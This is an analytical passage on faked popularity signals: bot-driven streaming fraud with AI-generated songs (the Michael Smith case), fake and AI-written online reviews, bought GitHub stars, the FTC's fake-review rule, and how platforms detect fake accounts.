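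Outsiders still have trouble getting the data. By 2023 Amazon Music had told the centre it could now supply all the data the study needed. In July 2026 the French Sénat's *Le Centre national de la musique en mode majeur* (2026) still judged the cooperation of Amazon, Apple and YouTube insufficient. The report called for new research on streaming fraud and a law requiring services to share their data with the centre.

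### Fans or fraud

The French centre defines a legitimate stream as the voluntary act of a human user who intends to listen to a song. It defines manipulation as the artificial creation of plays, by humans or machines, to earn income, improve a chart position or influence recommendations. Stream farms are clearly manipulation. A fan who loops a new single all night with the sound off is harder to classify, because the fan is a person who loves the song but is playing it to help it chart. Osborne reports that some "superfans" also set up false accounts to multiply their favourite artist's plays. This is a Sybil attack, the same method the Korean agencies paid for, even if no money changes hands.

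Campaigns in which people pay for their own copies have been tolerated more. In 2009 an online campaign against the television talent show The X Factor took Rage Against the Machine's "Killing in the Name", then 17 years old, to number one in Britain. Many buyers must have cared more about making a point than about the song, but each had paid for it, and the sales counted.

Chart compilers have disagreed about which sales and plays should count, and the British ones have changed their rules repeatedly. In the 1980s they kept the punk band Crass out of the chart for selling its records too cheaply. The BPI later dropped its limits on retail prices, apart from a ban on free records, because the major record companies wanted to discount. In 1994, a fan could buy three formats of a single and all three would count, but a fourth would not. Billboard has always counted radio play, which British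 compilers leave out of their singles chart, and it added YouTube in 2013, five years before they did. Billboard objects to bundles, while British rules still allow a record to come with posters or stickers. Osborne attributes much of this to who pays for the chart, since the British chart has never been independent of the industry.

Streaming services have to make the same judgement automatically. In 2021 Qobuz flagged users who streamed for abnormally long stretches or played one artist abnormally often, as a devoted fan might on release day. Deezer removed all the streams a suspect user had made that day. Spotify looked at the track instead, which is less likely to penalise a single keen listener but can penalise an artist for a stranger's actions. The French centre lists harming a competitor among the motives for buying fake streams, because a service may take down a track that attracts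 them. It also found that the services could not identify who had ordered the fake streams. This was already a problem when the suspects were the artist's team and its rivals, and it became harder to solve once people with no link to the artist could bet on the chart.

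## AI-made songs and automated listeners

Most of the fake streams that the French centre counted in 2021 went to tracks far from the charts, so whoever sent them probably wanted royalties. The difficulty was finding enough songs to spread the plays over. In the best documented case, the American musician Michael Smith solved this problem with AI.

### What fake streams do to the pool

A streaming service typically divides two pools of revenue pro rata. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), the services pay one part of their revenue to songwriters and publishers through collecting bodies, which divide it, and another part to performers and record companies through labels and distributors. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) names Spotify and Apple Music among the services that pay pro rata.

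Suppose a service has $1 million to pay out for a month in which people streamed songs 200 million times, so each stream earns 0.5 cents. A faker then adds 50 million streams, although any service would probably notice a much smaller share than that. The same $1 million is now split across 250 million streams, so each one earns 0.4 cents.

| Rights holder | Streams | Payment without fakes | Payment with fakes |
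|---|---|---|---|
| Large label | 120 million | $600,000 | $480,000 |
| Small label | 79 million | $395,000 | $316,000 |
| Solo musician | 1 million | $5,000 | $4,000 |
| Faker | 50 million | $0 | $200,000 |
| Total paid | | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Every honest rights holder loses 20%, which is the fakes' share of all streams. The loss always equals that share, so if a service pays out on a month in which 3% of streams are fake, everyone else earns 3% less than they should. The solo musician in the example would have trouble noticing, because their stream count is correct and the rate per stream varies for many other reasons.

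Fake accounts on paid plans add some money to the royalty pool, but far less than they take out. Say a $10 monthly subscription adds $7 to the pool. One of Smith's accounts could play about 636 songs a day, or 19,080 in a 30-day month, which would earn $95 at half a cent each. The other $88 comes out of what ordinary subscribers paid. This is why, as the trade site CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* explains, a fraudster can collect more in royalties than the subscriptions cost. If services instead split each subscriber's payment among only the songs that subscriber played, an account could never generate more in royalties than it added to the pool. Fraudsters could still profit from hacked accounts, since somebody else pays for them.

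### Michael Smith's arithmetic

Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, started in 2017, and his lawyers told the court that he first used bots to stream his own catalogue, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Prosecutors said he registered thousands of accounts in invented names, hired people to type in the details, and signed the accounts up for family plans because those cost less per user. Small scripts on rented cloud computers then played his songs nonstop, they said. Between 2020 and 2023 he spent more than $1.3 million of the royalties on accounts, about a sixth of what the court eventually made him forfeit.

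On 20 October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of what his bots could earn. He had 1,040 bot accounts, 20 on each of 52 cloud accounts. If each streamed about 636 songs a day, they could produce 661,440 streams a day. He assumed half a cent per stream, which comes to $3,307.20 a day, $99,216 in a 30-day month and $1,207,128 a year. The estimate assumes that the bots stream around the clock, since 636 songs in 24 hours leaves about two minutes and 16 seconds for each.

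Later reports give much larger numbers. Compton (2026), in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*, reports up to 10,000 bot accounts running at a time. The indictment mentions both "over a thousand" accounts in simultaneous use at the height of the scheme and as many as 10,000 active accounts at certain points. The larger number may include accounts that were not all streaming at once. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) reports 80.9 million streams in one month of 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*, the month was April and the streams came from family accounts on YouTube Music alone.

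The 80.9 million streams in 30 days average 2.7 million a day, about four times the 2017 estimate of 661,440, on one service out of at least four. The two figures are compatible because they come from different stages of the scheme. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* places the 661,440 streams at the peak of the operation, but Smith wrote the email with that figure in the first year, before he had any AI songs. At 636 songs a day per account, the higher figure would take 4,240 accounts, well within the total of 10,000.

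The claim that Smith out-streamed Taylor Swift, which appears in headlines such as IBTimes UK's *Man Who Used AI Songs and 10,000 Bots to Out-Stream Taylor Swift* (2026), is also based on streams from April 2023. Novaknown reports that Swift's entire catalogue drew 9.3 million streams that month, but that number covers only family plans on YouTube Music, so the comparison is narrow.

Smith's income did not grow as fast as his streams. At half a cent each, the streams of April 2023 would have brought in about $404,500 in one month. In February 2024 he boasted of over 4 billion streams and $12 million in royalties since 2019, or about 0.3 cents a stream. Prosecutors first accused him of taking more than $10 million and later put the figure at a little over $8 million. Some of the difference may come from exaggeration by Smith, and some from money that services withheld.

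### Why he needed hundreds of thousands of songs

Smith's problem was that millions of plays on a song with no fans look suspicious. Prosecutors gave the example of a billion fake streams, which would be suspicious on one song but harder to detect across tens of thousands, where they thought each song would get only "a couple" of plays. Spreading streams over more songs does make them harder to detect, but a billion plays over 50,000 songs is 20,000 each, far more than the prosecutors thought.

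| Songs in the catalogue | Plays per song per day, 2017 estimate | Plays per song per day, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,614 | 26,967 |
| 10,000 | 66 | 270 |
| 200,000 | 3 | 13 |

In October 2018, Smith wrote to two partners that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams". In May 2019 he complained that he couldn't run the bots without content, and that when one song got too many streams, "it comes down". He had already tried using a music publicist's catalogue and offering to stream other musicians' work for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither gave him enough songs.

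In 2018 Smith began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter, whom prosecutors did not name. The bots first streamed the AI songs that October, in what the promoter called a "proof of concept". Under a contract of February 2019, the company would supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month and Smith would own all the rights. He would pay it $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue from the songs, whichever was greater. By June 2019 he reported 88 million streams and about $110,000 a month. Fifteen per cent of that is $16,500, so each song cost him between $1.65 and $16.50. Paying people to write and record thousands of songs a month would have cost far more, and Smith would have had to pay them before he knew whether the songs would earn royalties.

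The songs did not have to be good, because no one was going to listen to them. The company's chief executive described them to Smith as "instant music", not music. The files arrived with random strings of letters and numbers for names, and Smith replaced these with random words, creating songs such as "Zygotic Washstands" and artists such as "Calm Baseball". In August 2020 the chief executive told him that the quality was now 10 to 20 times better and that the software could generate vocals. Prosecutors argued that these improvements made the songs less likely to expose the scheme.

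### Warnings, plea and sentence

Several companies suspected Smith early. In March 2018 a distributor, which delivers musicians' recordings to streaming services, told him that one of his songs showed the usual signs of streaming abuse. He replied that he had no intention of committing fraud and asked the distributor to release the song anyway. In or about October 2018 the distributor told him that several services had now reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. Smith called this "absolutely wrong and crazy".

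Novaknown argues that this warning taught Smith how to avoid the next one. It may have, but the order of events is unclear. Smith sent his email about needing a ton of content on 4 October, and the distributor's second warning may have come later that month. The article also says that the streaming services paid him until prosecutors charged him in 2024, which is too simple. In March 2019 one service concluded that he had faked streams, and Smith wrote to demand that it reinstate his music and release the money it was withholding. He could still use other services and distributors. As late as March 2023, he was promising a Florida distributor that he would not fake streams.

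That same month the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that collects one type of songwriter royalty from American services, stopped paying him and confronted him about the fraud. His representatives insisted that the works were "human-authored". After Smith's guilty plea, the MLC said that it had identified the fraud early, according to Music Business Worldwide. This seems overstated because the scheme was already in its sixth year, although the law under which the MLC operates dates only from 2018. The MLC could withhold only the royalties that passed through it. The money for the recordings reached Smith by another route, and his 80.9 million streams on YouTube Music came in April 2023, after the MLC had stopped paying him.

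Federal prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. On 19 March 2026 he pleaded guilty to a single conspiracy count with a maximum of five years and agreed to forfeit the $8,091,843.64 he had taken. Judge John Koeltl sentenced him on 6 October 2026 to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026), followed by two years of supervised release (Cowen, *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted nearly four years, and IBTimes UK reports that probation officials had advised two.

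Smith's lawyers asked for no prison time. They described the money as "a drop in an ocean" and said that its loss had not seriously hurt any single musician. The second claim is close to true, because the pro-rata pool spread the loss of about $8 million over seven years and among every rights holder on several services. Spreading the loss did not reduce the total, however, and Koeltl answered that "the victims are the artists". The lawyers also said that labels and publishers throughout the business used artificial streaming. That may be true, and the French study suggests that a good deal of fraud goes unpunished, but it is a weak defence for someone who did it for seven years and lied each time anyone asked.

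Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that the defence thought the publicity around the case was deterrent enough. An industry group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, told the court that people fake streams because they see little legal risk in it. The group has the better argument, because forfeiture takes back earnings only from fakers who get caught. If forfeiture were the only penalty, someone who expected a one-in-ten chance of being caught would still expect to keep nine-tenths of the takings. To deter faking, *F* in the faker's sum has to include something worse than giving the money back.

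A Danish court had already jailed a man for the same kind of fraud. Music Business Worldwide reports that he was sentenced to 18 months in March 2024 for data fraud and copyright infringement, after he used bots to inflate the streams of 689 tracks on Apple Music, Spotify and the Danish service YouSee Musik. In February 2025 an appeal court found evidence of more extensive fraud and raised the sentence to 24 months, six more than Smith received. The copyright charge suggests that he used at least some music that belonged to other people instead of making his own.

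### Deezer's count of AI music

Smith needed a private contract to get thousands of AI songs, but anyone can now make them with generators such as Suno and Udio. The Next Web (2026) reports that the French streaming service Deezer found AI songs made up roughly 10% of its daily uploads in January 2025, 18% that April and 34% in November. Their share passed half in June 2026.

| Month in 2026 | AI tracks uploaded per day | Share of all uploads | Other tracks per day (implied) |
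|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June | 90,000 | just over 50% | just under 90,000 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that the number of other tracks hardly changed. So far, AI songs have mostly added to the other tracks rather than replaced them.

Few people listen to fully AI-generated songs. They account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent, depending on the month. Press reports often give the 85% figure without the "up to". Across its whole catalogue, Deezer found that 8% of streams were fraudulent. It pays no royalties on the fake streams it catches, but if it had caught none of them, every honest rights holder would have earned 8% less.

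Even if AI tracks had 3% of streams all year and 85% of those were fake, fake AI streams would make up about 2.6% of all streams, or about a third of the 8% that were fake. If AI tracks had 1% of streams, the share would be about a tenth. So by Deezer's figures, at least two-thirds of fake streams went to music that it did not classify as fully AI-generated. Deezer may have failed to recognise some of that music as AI work, but many tracks would have to be misclassified to reverse the result.

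Deezer measures AI-made tracks and fake streams separately. One tool examines a track's audio and flags the output of known generators. Another process decides whether a stream came from a real listener, and later sections explain how such filters work. The track tool can miss music from generators it does not know, and its figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks, so a song with an AI backing and a human singer would not count. The stream filter counts only the fraud it detects. Deezer flagged 2.6% of French streams as fake in 2021 and 8% of all its streams in 2025. The increase could reflect more fraud, better detection or the difference between France and other countries.

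Deezer's own policy also raises the 85% figure. The service keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and playlists, so fewer people come across them. That lowers the number of genuine streams and raises the share that is fake. On a service that recommended AI songs freely, the same amount of fraud would make up a smaller percentage of their streams.

Deezer also says that fake streams are the main purpose of uploading AI music. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they look, because they count streams, not uploaders. If 99 hobbyists each uploaded a song that got ten real plays, and one fraudster uploaded a song that got 6,000 plays from bots, about 86% of the streams would be fake even though 99% of the uploaders were honest. Deezer may well be right, given the volume, and its staff can see who uploads what. But it also sells its detection technology to other companies, so it benefits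 if people think the problem is large.

Deezer's figures are also weak evidence about other services. SoundGuys' *Nearly half of all new music uploaded to Deezer is AI-generated* (2026) describes Deezer as the only platform that both tags AI music and publishes the numbers. Distributors usually send a track to many services, so the AI-generated share of uploads may be similar elsewhere. The share of fake streams could easily differ, because fraudsters send bots where royalties are high and checks are weak. Deezer's reputation for catching AI music probably makes it less attractive to them.

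### What AI changed

Smith's scheme ran for about a year without AI, and most of it never needed any. People typed in the account details, simple scripts of a long-established kind played the songs, and a word list was enough for the titles. In a 2026 press release, the U.S. Department of Justice described the fraud as carried out with the help of "super intelligence", which is an exaggerated description of a song generator from 2018.

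AI didn't make the bots faster either. In October 2017, Smith estimated his 1,040 accounts could earn $99,216 a month. In June 2019, with AI songs, he was earning about $110,000 a month. The accounts could already produce streams on that scale in 2017, but he didn't have enough songs to hide them among. AI removed that limit at a few dollars a song, and by 2023 he could stream several times as much. In the faker's sum, cheap songs raised *p*, the chance that the payout stands, much more than they lowered the price of a stream.

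This advantage matters only under a linear payoff. The Korean agencies that bought chart places needed just 15 songs, and even for royalties, the Danish man used only 689 tracks. Deezer also finds fake streams on music not classified as AI-generated, which suggests that many people still commit royalty fraud with ordinary recordings, perhaps on too small a scale for the number of songs to matter much.

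AI songs also leave evidence that human recordings would not, because a detector can recognise the output of a known generator however few plays each track gets. The number of songs can raise suspicion too, as it did in Smith's case. Spreading the streams across many songs made each one look ordinary, but the MLC questioned how one man could produce so much music so quickly, and Smith's representatives had to explain how he wrote and recorded it all.

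## Fake reviews and fake software stars

Fake reviews and fake software stars bring in money only by influencing other people's decisions, so their payoff is harder to measure than a royalty. The best estimates come from economists who compared similar businesses with different ratings.

### What an extra star earns

Higher ratings bring in sales partly because shoppers prefer them and partly because they move a seller up in search results. Proserpio, Hollenbeck and He (2021) point out in *How Fake Customer Reviews Do — and Don’t — Work* that Amazon and similar sites factor ratings into their search rankings.

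Good food brings a restaurant both good reviews and more customers, so comparing well-rated restaurants with poorly rated ones can't show how much the rating itself affects revenue. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011), the economist Michael Luca avoided this problem by using the rounding of ratings on the review site Yelp. Yelp rounded each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star before displaying it. A restaurant averaging 3.24 appeared with three stars and one averaging 3.26 with three and a half, although diners had rated them almost identically. If revenue jumps at that threshold, the displayed stars are the likely cause.

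Luca matched Yelp ratings with state revenue records for Seattle's restaurants from 2003 to 2009. An extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%. The whole effect came from independent restaurants, presumably because diners already knew what to expect from chains. According to Harvard Magazine's *HBS Study Finds Positive Yelp Reviews Boost Business* (2011), chains also lost market share.

The estimate assumes that owners were not pushing their own restaurants over the rounding thresholds, but rounding gives them a reason to. At Luca's rates, an extra half star is worth $25,000 to $45,000 a year to an independent restaurant that takes in $1 million. A restaurant with 50 reviews averaging 3.2 needs only two fake five-star reviews to gain the half star, while one with 1,000 reviews and the same average needs 29. The payoff comes from crossing a threshold, as it does with a place in the Top 40, but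 a business with few reviews can cross it with very few fake ones.

### Who bought reviews when people wrote them

Researchers usually can't tell whether a particular review is fake, so they look for patterns that honest customers would be unlikely to produce. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only customers could. Faking a review on Expedia therefore meant paying for a booking. The sample covered 3,082 hotels and half a million reviews, according to PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews*.

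A hotel's ratings may differ between TripAdvisor and Expedia simply because the sites attract different travellers, so Mayzlin and her colleagues asked whether the difference was larger for hotels with more to gain from cheating. They argued that an independent hotel whose owner has no others gains the most, and a branded chain hotel whose owner has several gains the least. Relative to Expedia, TripAdvisor had a larger share of five-star reviews for the hotels with the most to gain than for other hotels. Their neighbours had more one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, which suggests that some owners were also faking bad reviews of their competitors. The method can't identify individual fake reviews, and it would miss any faking that was equally common among all kinds of hotel.

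In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Georgios Zervas instead used Yelp's own filter, which hides reviews it classes as suspicious, as a proxy for fraud. They collected more than 316,000 reviews of Boston restaurants, of which Yelp had hidden over 50,000, or about 16%, according to MarTech's *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts*. Boston University's summary said that at least 16% of the reviews were fake, which goes too far because a filter also hides honest reviews and misses some fakes.

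Restaurants were more likely to have suspicious praise among their hidden reviews when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains were the least likely. Restaurants with more direct competitors attracted more suspicious criticism. The result for chains fits Luca's estimates, in which ratings affected revenue only for independents. The result for restaurants with few reviews fits the fact that a few fakes can move an average based on few ratings.

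Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in large private Facebook groups. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2020) identifies products from these groups and tracks their ratings, reviews, sales ranks, advertising and prices. This is better evidence than reviews that a filter flags as suspicious, because the sellers were openly asking for reviews. A recruited reviewer can buy the product and get a refund from the seller, so the review carries Amazon's "Verified Purchase" badge.

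Sellers who bought fake reviews included some whose products already had many reviews and high ratings, perhaps because the search ranking rewards staying ahead as well as catching up. Average ratings and the number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio also used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to separate the effect of ratings from other things the sellers were doing, and found a large effect on sales (*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*). UCLA Anderson Review reports that sellers who bought reviews raised their prices and still sold 27.2% more units on average, while honest sellers lost market share to lower-quality products.

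### AI-written reviews and fake reviews

These studies all describe fakes that people wrote, usually one at a time. Language models made the writing almost free. In March 2023, OpenAI charged developers $0.002 for about 750 words of text. The average Trustpilot review is 33 words long, so generating one cost less than a hundredth of a cent. Some sites still require a faker to pay for a purchase, so cheaper text helps fakers most on sites where anyone can post.

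An AI-written review can be honest. A customer who disliked a kettle may ask a chatbot to turn a few complaints into a paragraph, and people can write fake reviews without AI. Studies that count AI-written reviews are therefore not counting fakes, although press reports often use the two terms interchangeably.

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) avoided part of this problem by making the fakes themselves. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and told OpenAI's o1 model to write 25 more in the same casual style. They then asked 288 people in Britain to sort the 50 reviews into human-written and AI-generated. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the AI-written ones, mainly because they tended to assume reviews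 were real. They were more suspicious of positive reviews than negative ones, so negative fakes were especially likely to fool them.

Seven language models did no better, with accuracies from 35.6% to 50%. Most of them called nearly everything real. Even o1, which had written the fakes, identified only about 1% of them. The models date from early 2025. Newer ones may be better at spotting fakes, but they can also write better ones. The experiment is small, and it tests whether people can recognise AI writing rather than dishonest reviews. The reviews it counts as real were simply posted on Amazon, and sellers may have paid for some of them.

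Software trained to detect AI-generated reviews does much better on familiar material. Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, generated a large set of reviews of businesses and Google services and trained a classifier on it. On unseen reviews from the same set, the classifier scored 99.98% on a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms. Its performance dropped on an outside benchmark of Reddit posts, news and film reviews. Fakers can use any model they choose, so the 99.98% score probably greatly overstates how well the classifier would work on a real review site. Deezer's detector for AI songs also does worse on output from generators it was not trained on.

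Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector, ran it on nearly 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 best-selling Amazon products and estimated in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* that 3% were AI-written. According to TechRadar, 74% of the flagged reviews gave five stars, compared with 56% of the others, and 93% of the flagged reviews were verified purchases. These figures are equally consistent with sellers paying people to buy and praise a product and with satisfied customers using a chatbot to write their reviews. Pangram attributes only some of the flagged reviews to sellers. The 93% is hard to interpret because Pangram did not compare it with the verified share of the other reviews.

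For comparison, a 2023 British government study cited by Meng and colleagues estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake. The two figures come from different countries, sites and years, but if both are roughly right, either people wrote many of the fakes without AI or the AI-written ones escaped detection.

*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) examined when reviews changed, without trying to classify their text. The data covered 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI cut prices or released new models on ten dates. About 60% of the reviews were verified, meaning linked to a confirmed transaction or experience. If fakers use AI, a better model should change the unverified reviews but not the verified ones. Dover also worked on the hotel study, which likewise compared a place where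 faking is easy with one where it is hard.

In the week after these dates, the one-star share of unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the five-star share fell by 0.46 points. The average rating fell by about 0.02 stars. The effect was strongest three to five days after the event and came from new models, not price cuts, which makes sense because generating text was already so cheap that a price cut saved a faker almost nothing.

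Lerman and colleagues think that businesses mostly used the new models to attack competitors. Another explanation they offer is that Trustpilot's filter may catch self-praise more easily than attacks. Unhappy customers may also have used the new chatbot to write complaints they had been putting off. Those reviews would be AI-written, negative and honest, and many would be unverified. The researchers had also expected AI to make reviews more alike, but found no significant change in similarity or length. So the timing is decent evidence that new models affected reviews, but weaker evidence that the extra reviews were fake.

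The mostly positive reviews that Pangram flagged don't contradict the negative changes on Trustpilot. Pangram measured the total amount of detectable AI writing, nearly all of it by verified buyers. The Trustpilot study used verified reviews as its baseline, so an equal rise in AI writing among verified and unverified reviews would not appear in its results.

The review sites' own totals are less useful for measuring change because, as with Deezer's share of fake streams, a rise could simply reflect stricter filtering. According to the totals cited by Digital Commerce 360 (2026), Amazon blocked or removed more than 275 million fake reviews in 2024, Google 240 million reviews and Trustpilot about 4.5 million. Google's figure covers all policy violations, not only fakes.

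### Stars on GitHub

A GitHub star takes one click and contains no text, so language models can do little to make one cheaper. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) report that a web search in July 2024 found seven merchants selling stars for 10 cents to $1.62 each. The news reports and blog posts they collected describe start-ups buying stars because venture capitalists use them to judge a product, and programmers buying them to look better to employers.

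The researchers built StarScout, a tool for finding fake stars, and ran it on 326 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024. It looked for accounts that starred one project and did almost nothing else. It also looked for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects that acted together, where each project received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Merchants can hardly avoid this pattern when they promise quick delivery from a limited supply of accounts.

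StarScout flagged 6.0 million stars. An earlier version of the study had 4.5 million in its title, and later papers such as *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) still cite that title. Fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal, so not every project with fake stars had bought them. The researchers kept only projects where more than half of one month's stars, and more than a tenth of all stars, looked fake. This left 3.81 million stars on 18,617 projects, or about 1.2% of all stars in the period. At the peak in July 2024, about one in six projects that gained at least 50 stars that month had a fake star campaign.

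By January 2025, 90% of the suspected projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Judging by their names, most of the deleted projects were malicious, and many posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. StarScout also caught 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that other investigators had already uncovered. This is good evidence that the tool finds malicious projects. The evidence is weaker for the start-ups and research projects that remained online, because the high deletion rate has little bearing on them. Among the surviving projects that the researchers sorted by hand, AI was the largest category that looked legitimate, at 16.6%.

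Malware distributors need stars only to persuade a victim to download a file, and 84% of the suspected projects were active for less than ten days. An honest start-up needs the attention to last, and the researchers tested whether it does by following projects month by month. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, 0.03% more the month after, and 0.04% fewer after that. The association for real stars was about five times as strong in the first two months, and it stayed positive. These are correlations, and the later loss may reflect the kind of project whose owner buys stars. The gain in real stars lasted only two months, but the bought stars themselves may stay on the page much longer. On one malicious project, 175 of 197 were still there after a year.

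Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, ran an experiment, which is stronger evidence about cause. They randomly picked 100 of 622 new Python packages with public GitHub pages to receive extra stars. Friends and colleagues starred all 100, and 25 of them also got 50 bought stars each. The median number of stars rose from zero to between 20 and 65, depending on the group. Three months later, the researchers detected no effect on downloads or any other activity. In a second experiment, they raised some packages' download counts from about 20 to 100, again without a detectable effect.

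The experiment used a modest number of stars and was too small to detect a slight effect. Developers also have good reason to look beyond the star count, because a bad package can break their own software. Neither study tested whether fake stars influence investors. Investors may be less able to judge the code, and a start-up might need to look popular to them only once, during a funding round.

A more recent count illustrates how hard it is to tell fake stars from hype. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Ecosystem Health*, examined 15 open-source frameworks for building AI agents, using data up to March 2026. They flagged a star as anomalous if it met at least two of three conditions: the account was at most seven days old, its profile was empty, and the project received at least 50 stars in the same hour. In three projects, they flagged more than 5% of the stars.

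| | Langflow | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stars | 146,655 | 182,405 | 19,699 |
| Flagged as anomalous | 27.7% | 16.8% | 5.9% |
| From accounts at most seven days old | 27.2% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| From empty profiles | 56.1% | 27.6% | 25.3% |
| Given in a burst hour | 1.9% | 60.7% | 23.5% |
| Code contributors per 1,000 stars | 5 | 9 | 22 |

AutoGPT's flagged share of 16.8% is probably not a sign of fraud. The project went viral in April 2023, and 60.7% of its stars came in bursts. If empty profiles were as common in the bursts as at other times, they would account for 27.6% of the burst stars, or 16.8% of all its stars. That matches the flagged share, so the accounts in the bursts look no more suspicious than the rest.

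Langflow looks stranger, because more than a quarter of its stars came from accounts at most a week old, and most of the flagged stars came from accounts created the same day. But the flagged share depends almost entirely on the accounts being new, since at least 94% of those new accounts also had empty profiles, as new accounts often do. Zhang and colleagues suggest that news of IBM buying Langflow's parent company may have drawn genuine newcomers, and they don't claim that the stars are fake.

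They recommend looking instead at contributors, the people whose code a project received. LangChain, another of the frameworks, has about 41 contributors per 1,000 stars. Writing useful code used to take far more work than clicking a star, so contributions were a good sign of real interest. AI may make them less reliable. Zhang and colleagues note that AI-generated patches can already inflate the number of proposed code changes.

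### The American rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, already had some power to act against fake reviews. In August 2024 it unanimously adopted a rule specifically against them (Gennaro, 2025, *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews*), which took effect on 21 October. The rule lets the commission go straight to federal court and seek civil penalties (National Law Review, 2026, *Seeing Stars*). The maximum is $53,088 per violation.

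According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the rule bans fake reviews and reviews that misrepresent the writer's experience. It also bans paying for reviews that must be positive or negative, hiding negative reviews, and posting reviews by insiders or relatives without disclosing the connection. The ban concerns false accounts of a product, so a buyer who uses a chatbot to describe a real experience accurately is not writing a fake review. Pangram's statement that leaving AI-generated reviews is illegal under federal law is therefore too broad. The rule also covers buying and selling fake signs of social media influence, such as followers or views generated by a bot (Kelley Drye, 2025). It is unclear whether GitHub stars count as signs of social media influence.

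The first public enforcement came fourteen months after the rule took effect. On 22 December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies, which it did not name, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). The FTC based the letters on consumer complaints and information from the companies themselves. It did not conclude in the letters that any company had broken the rule, and it gave the recipients five days to respond.

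On 11 May 2026 the Justice Department and the Illinois attorney general sued Premium Home Service and its owner under the rule and two other laws. According to Inside Privacy, the plaintiffs allege that the business posed as a home repair company, employed no technicians, and created false online listings with addresses near its customers. The alleged fraud went far beyond reviews, so the case is a weak test of how the rule works against an ordinary shop that buys reviews.

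The maximum penalty is large enough to matter even if the chance of paying it is small. If a court treated each of 100 fake reviews as a violation, the seller could owe $5.3 million. A one-in-a-thousand chance of owing that much adds about $53 to the expected cost of each review, far more than the text costs. But ten letters and one lawsuit in the first nineteen months suggest that most sellers face a smaller chance, and a seller outside the United States may never have to pay.

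## How platforms detect fake activity, and how it adapts

Few people who fake a count face a court or a regulator, so the job of making faking unprofitable falls mostly to the platforms. Their filters lower *p* in the faker's sum, and their penalties raise *F*. Most filters look for the patterns that heavy use of an account leaves. An account that passes for a person takes money or effort to create, rent or steal, so fakers want to use each one heavily.

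### Unusual accounts and tracks

A platform can compare each account with ordinary users. An account that plays music around the clock, as Michael Smith's did, is easy to pick out. Record companies can likewise compare a track's statistics with normal listening. IMPALA's *Streaming Manipulation Guidance for Members* (2026), written for independent European labels, describes a playlist that drew almost no plays for months, quickly climbed to about 1,200 and then fell back to zero. Listeners never stopped one song on it before 30 seconds, the point at which a stream earns money, but they rarely played it to the end. Nearly all of them were men using phones. IMPALA warns that no single sign confirms manipulation, since a song that takes off on TikTok also produces a spike.

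Software can learn such patterns from fakes that the platform has already identified. Researchers sometimes buy their examples. For *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017), Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues set up bait pages and paid for Likes. But a detector trained on labelled examples misses kinds of fraud that nobody has labelled. In *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks*, Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues instead look for departures from normal behaviour, which can catch new kinds of fraud but also honest people with odd habits.

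*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues) explains that checks on single accounts miss many fakes and flag many real users, because honest people's habits vary so much. It cites an experiment in which researchers released their own fake accounts on Facebook. Facebook's automatic system caught only 20% of them, almost all because users had reported them. The experiment took place years before language models could write a convincing profile or answer a suspicious user's message.

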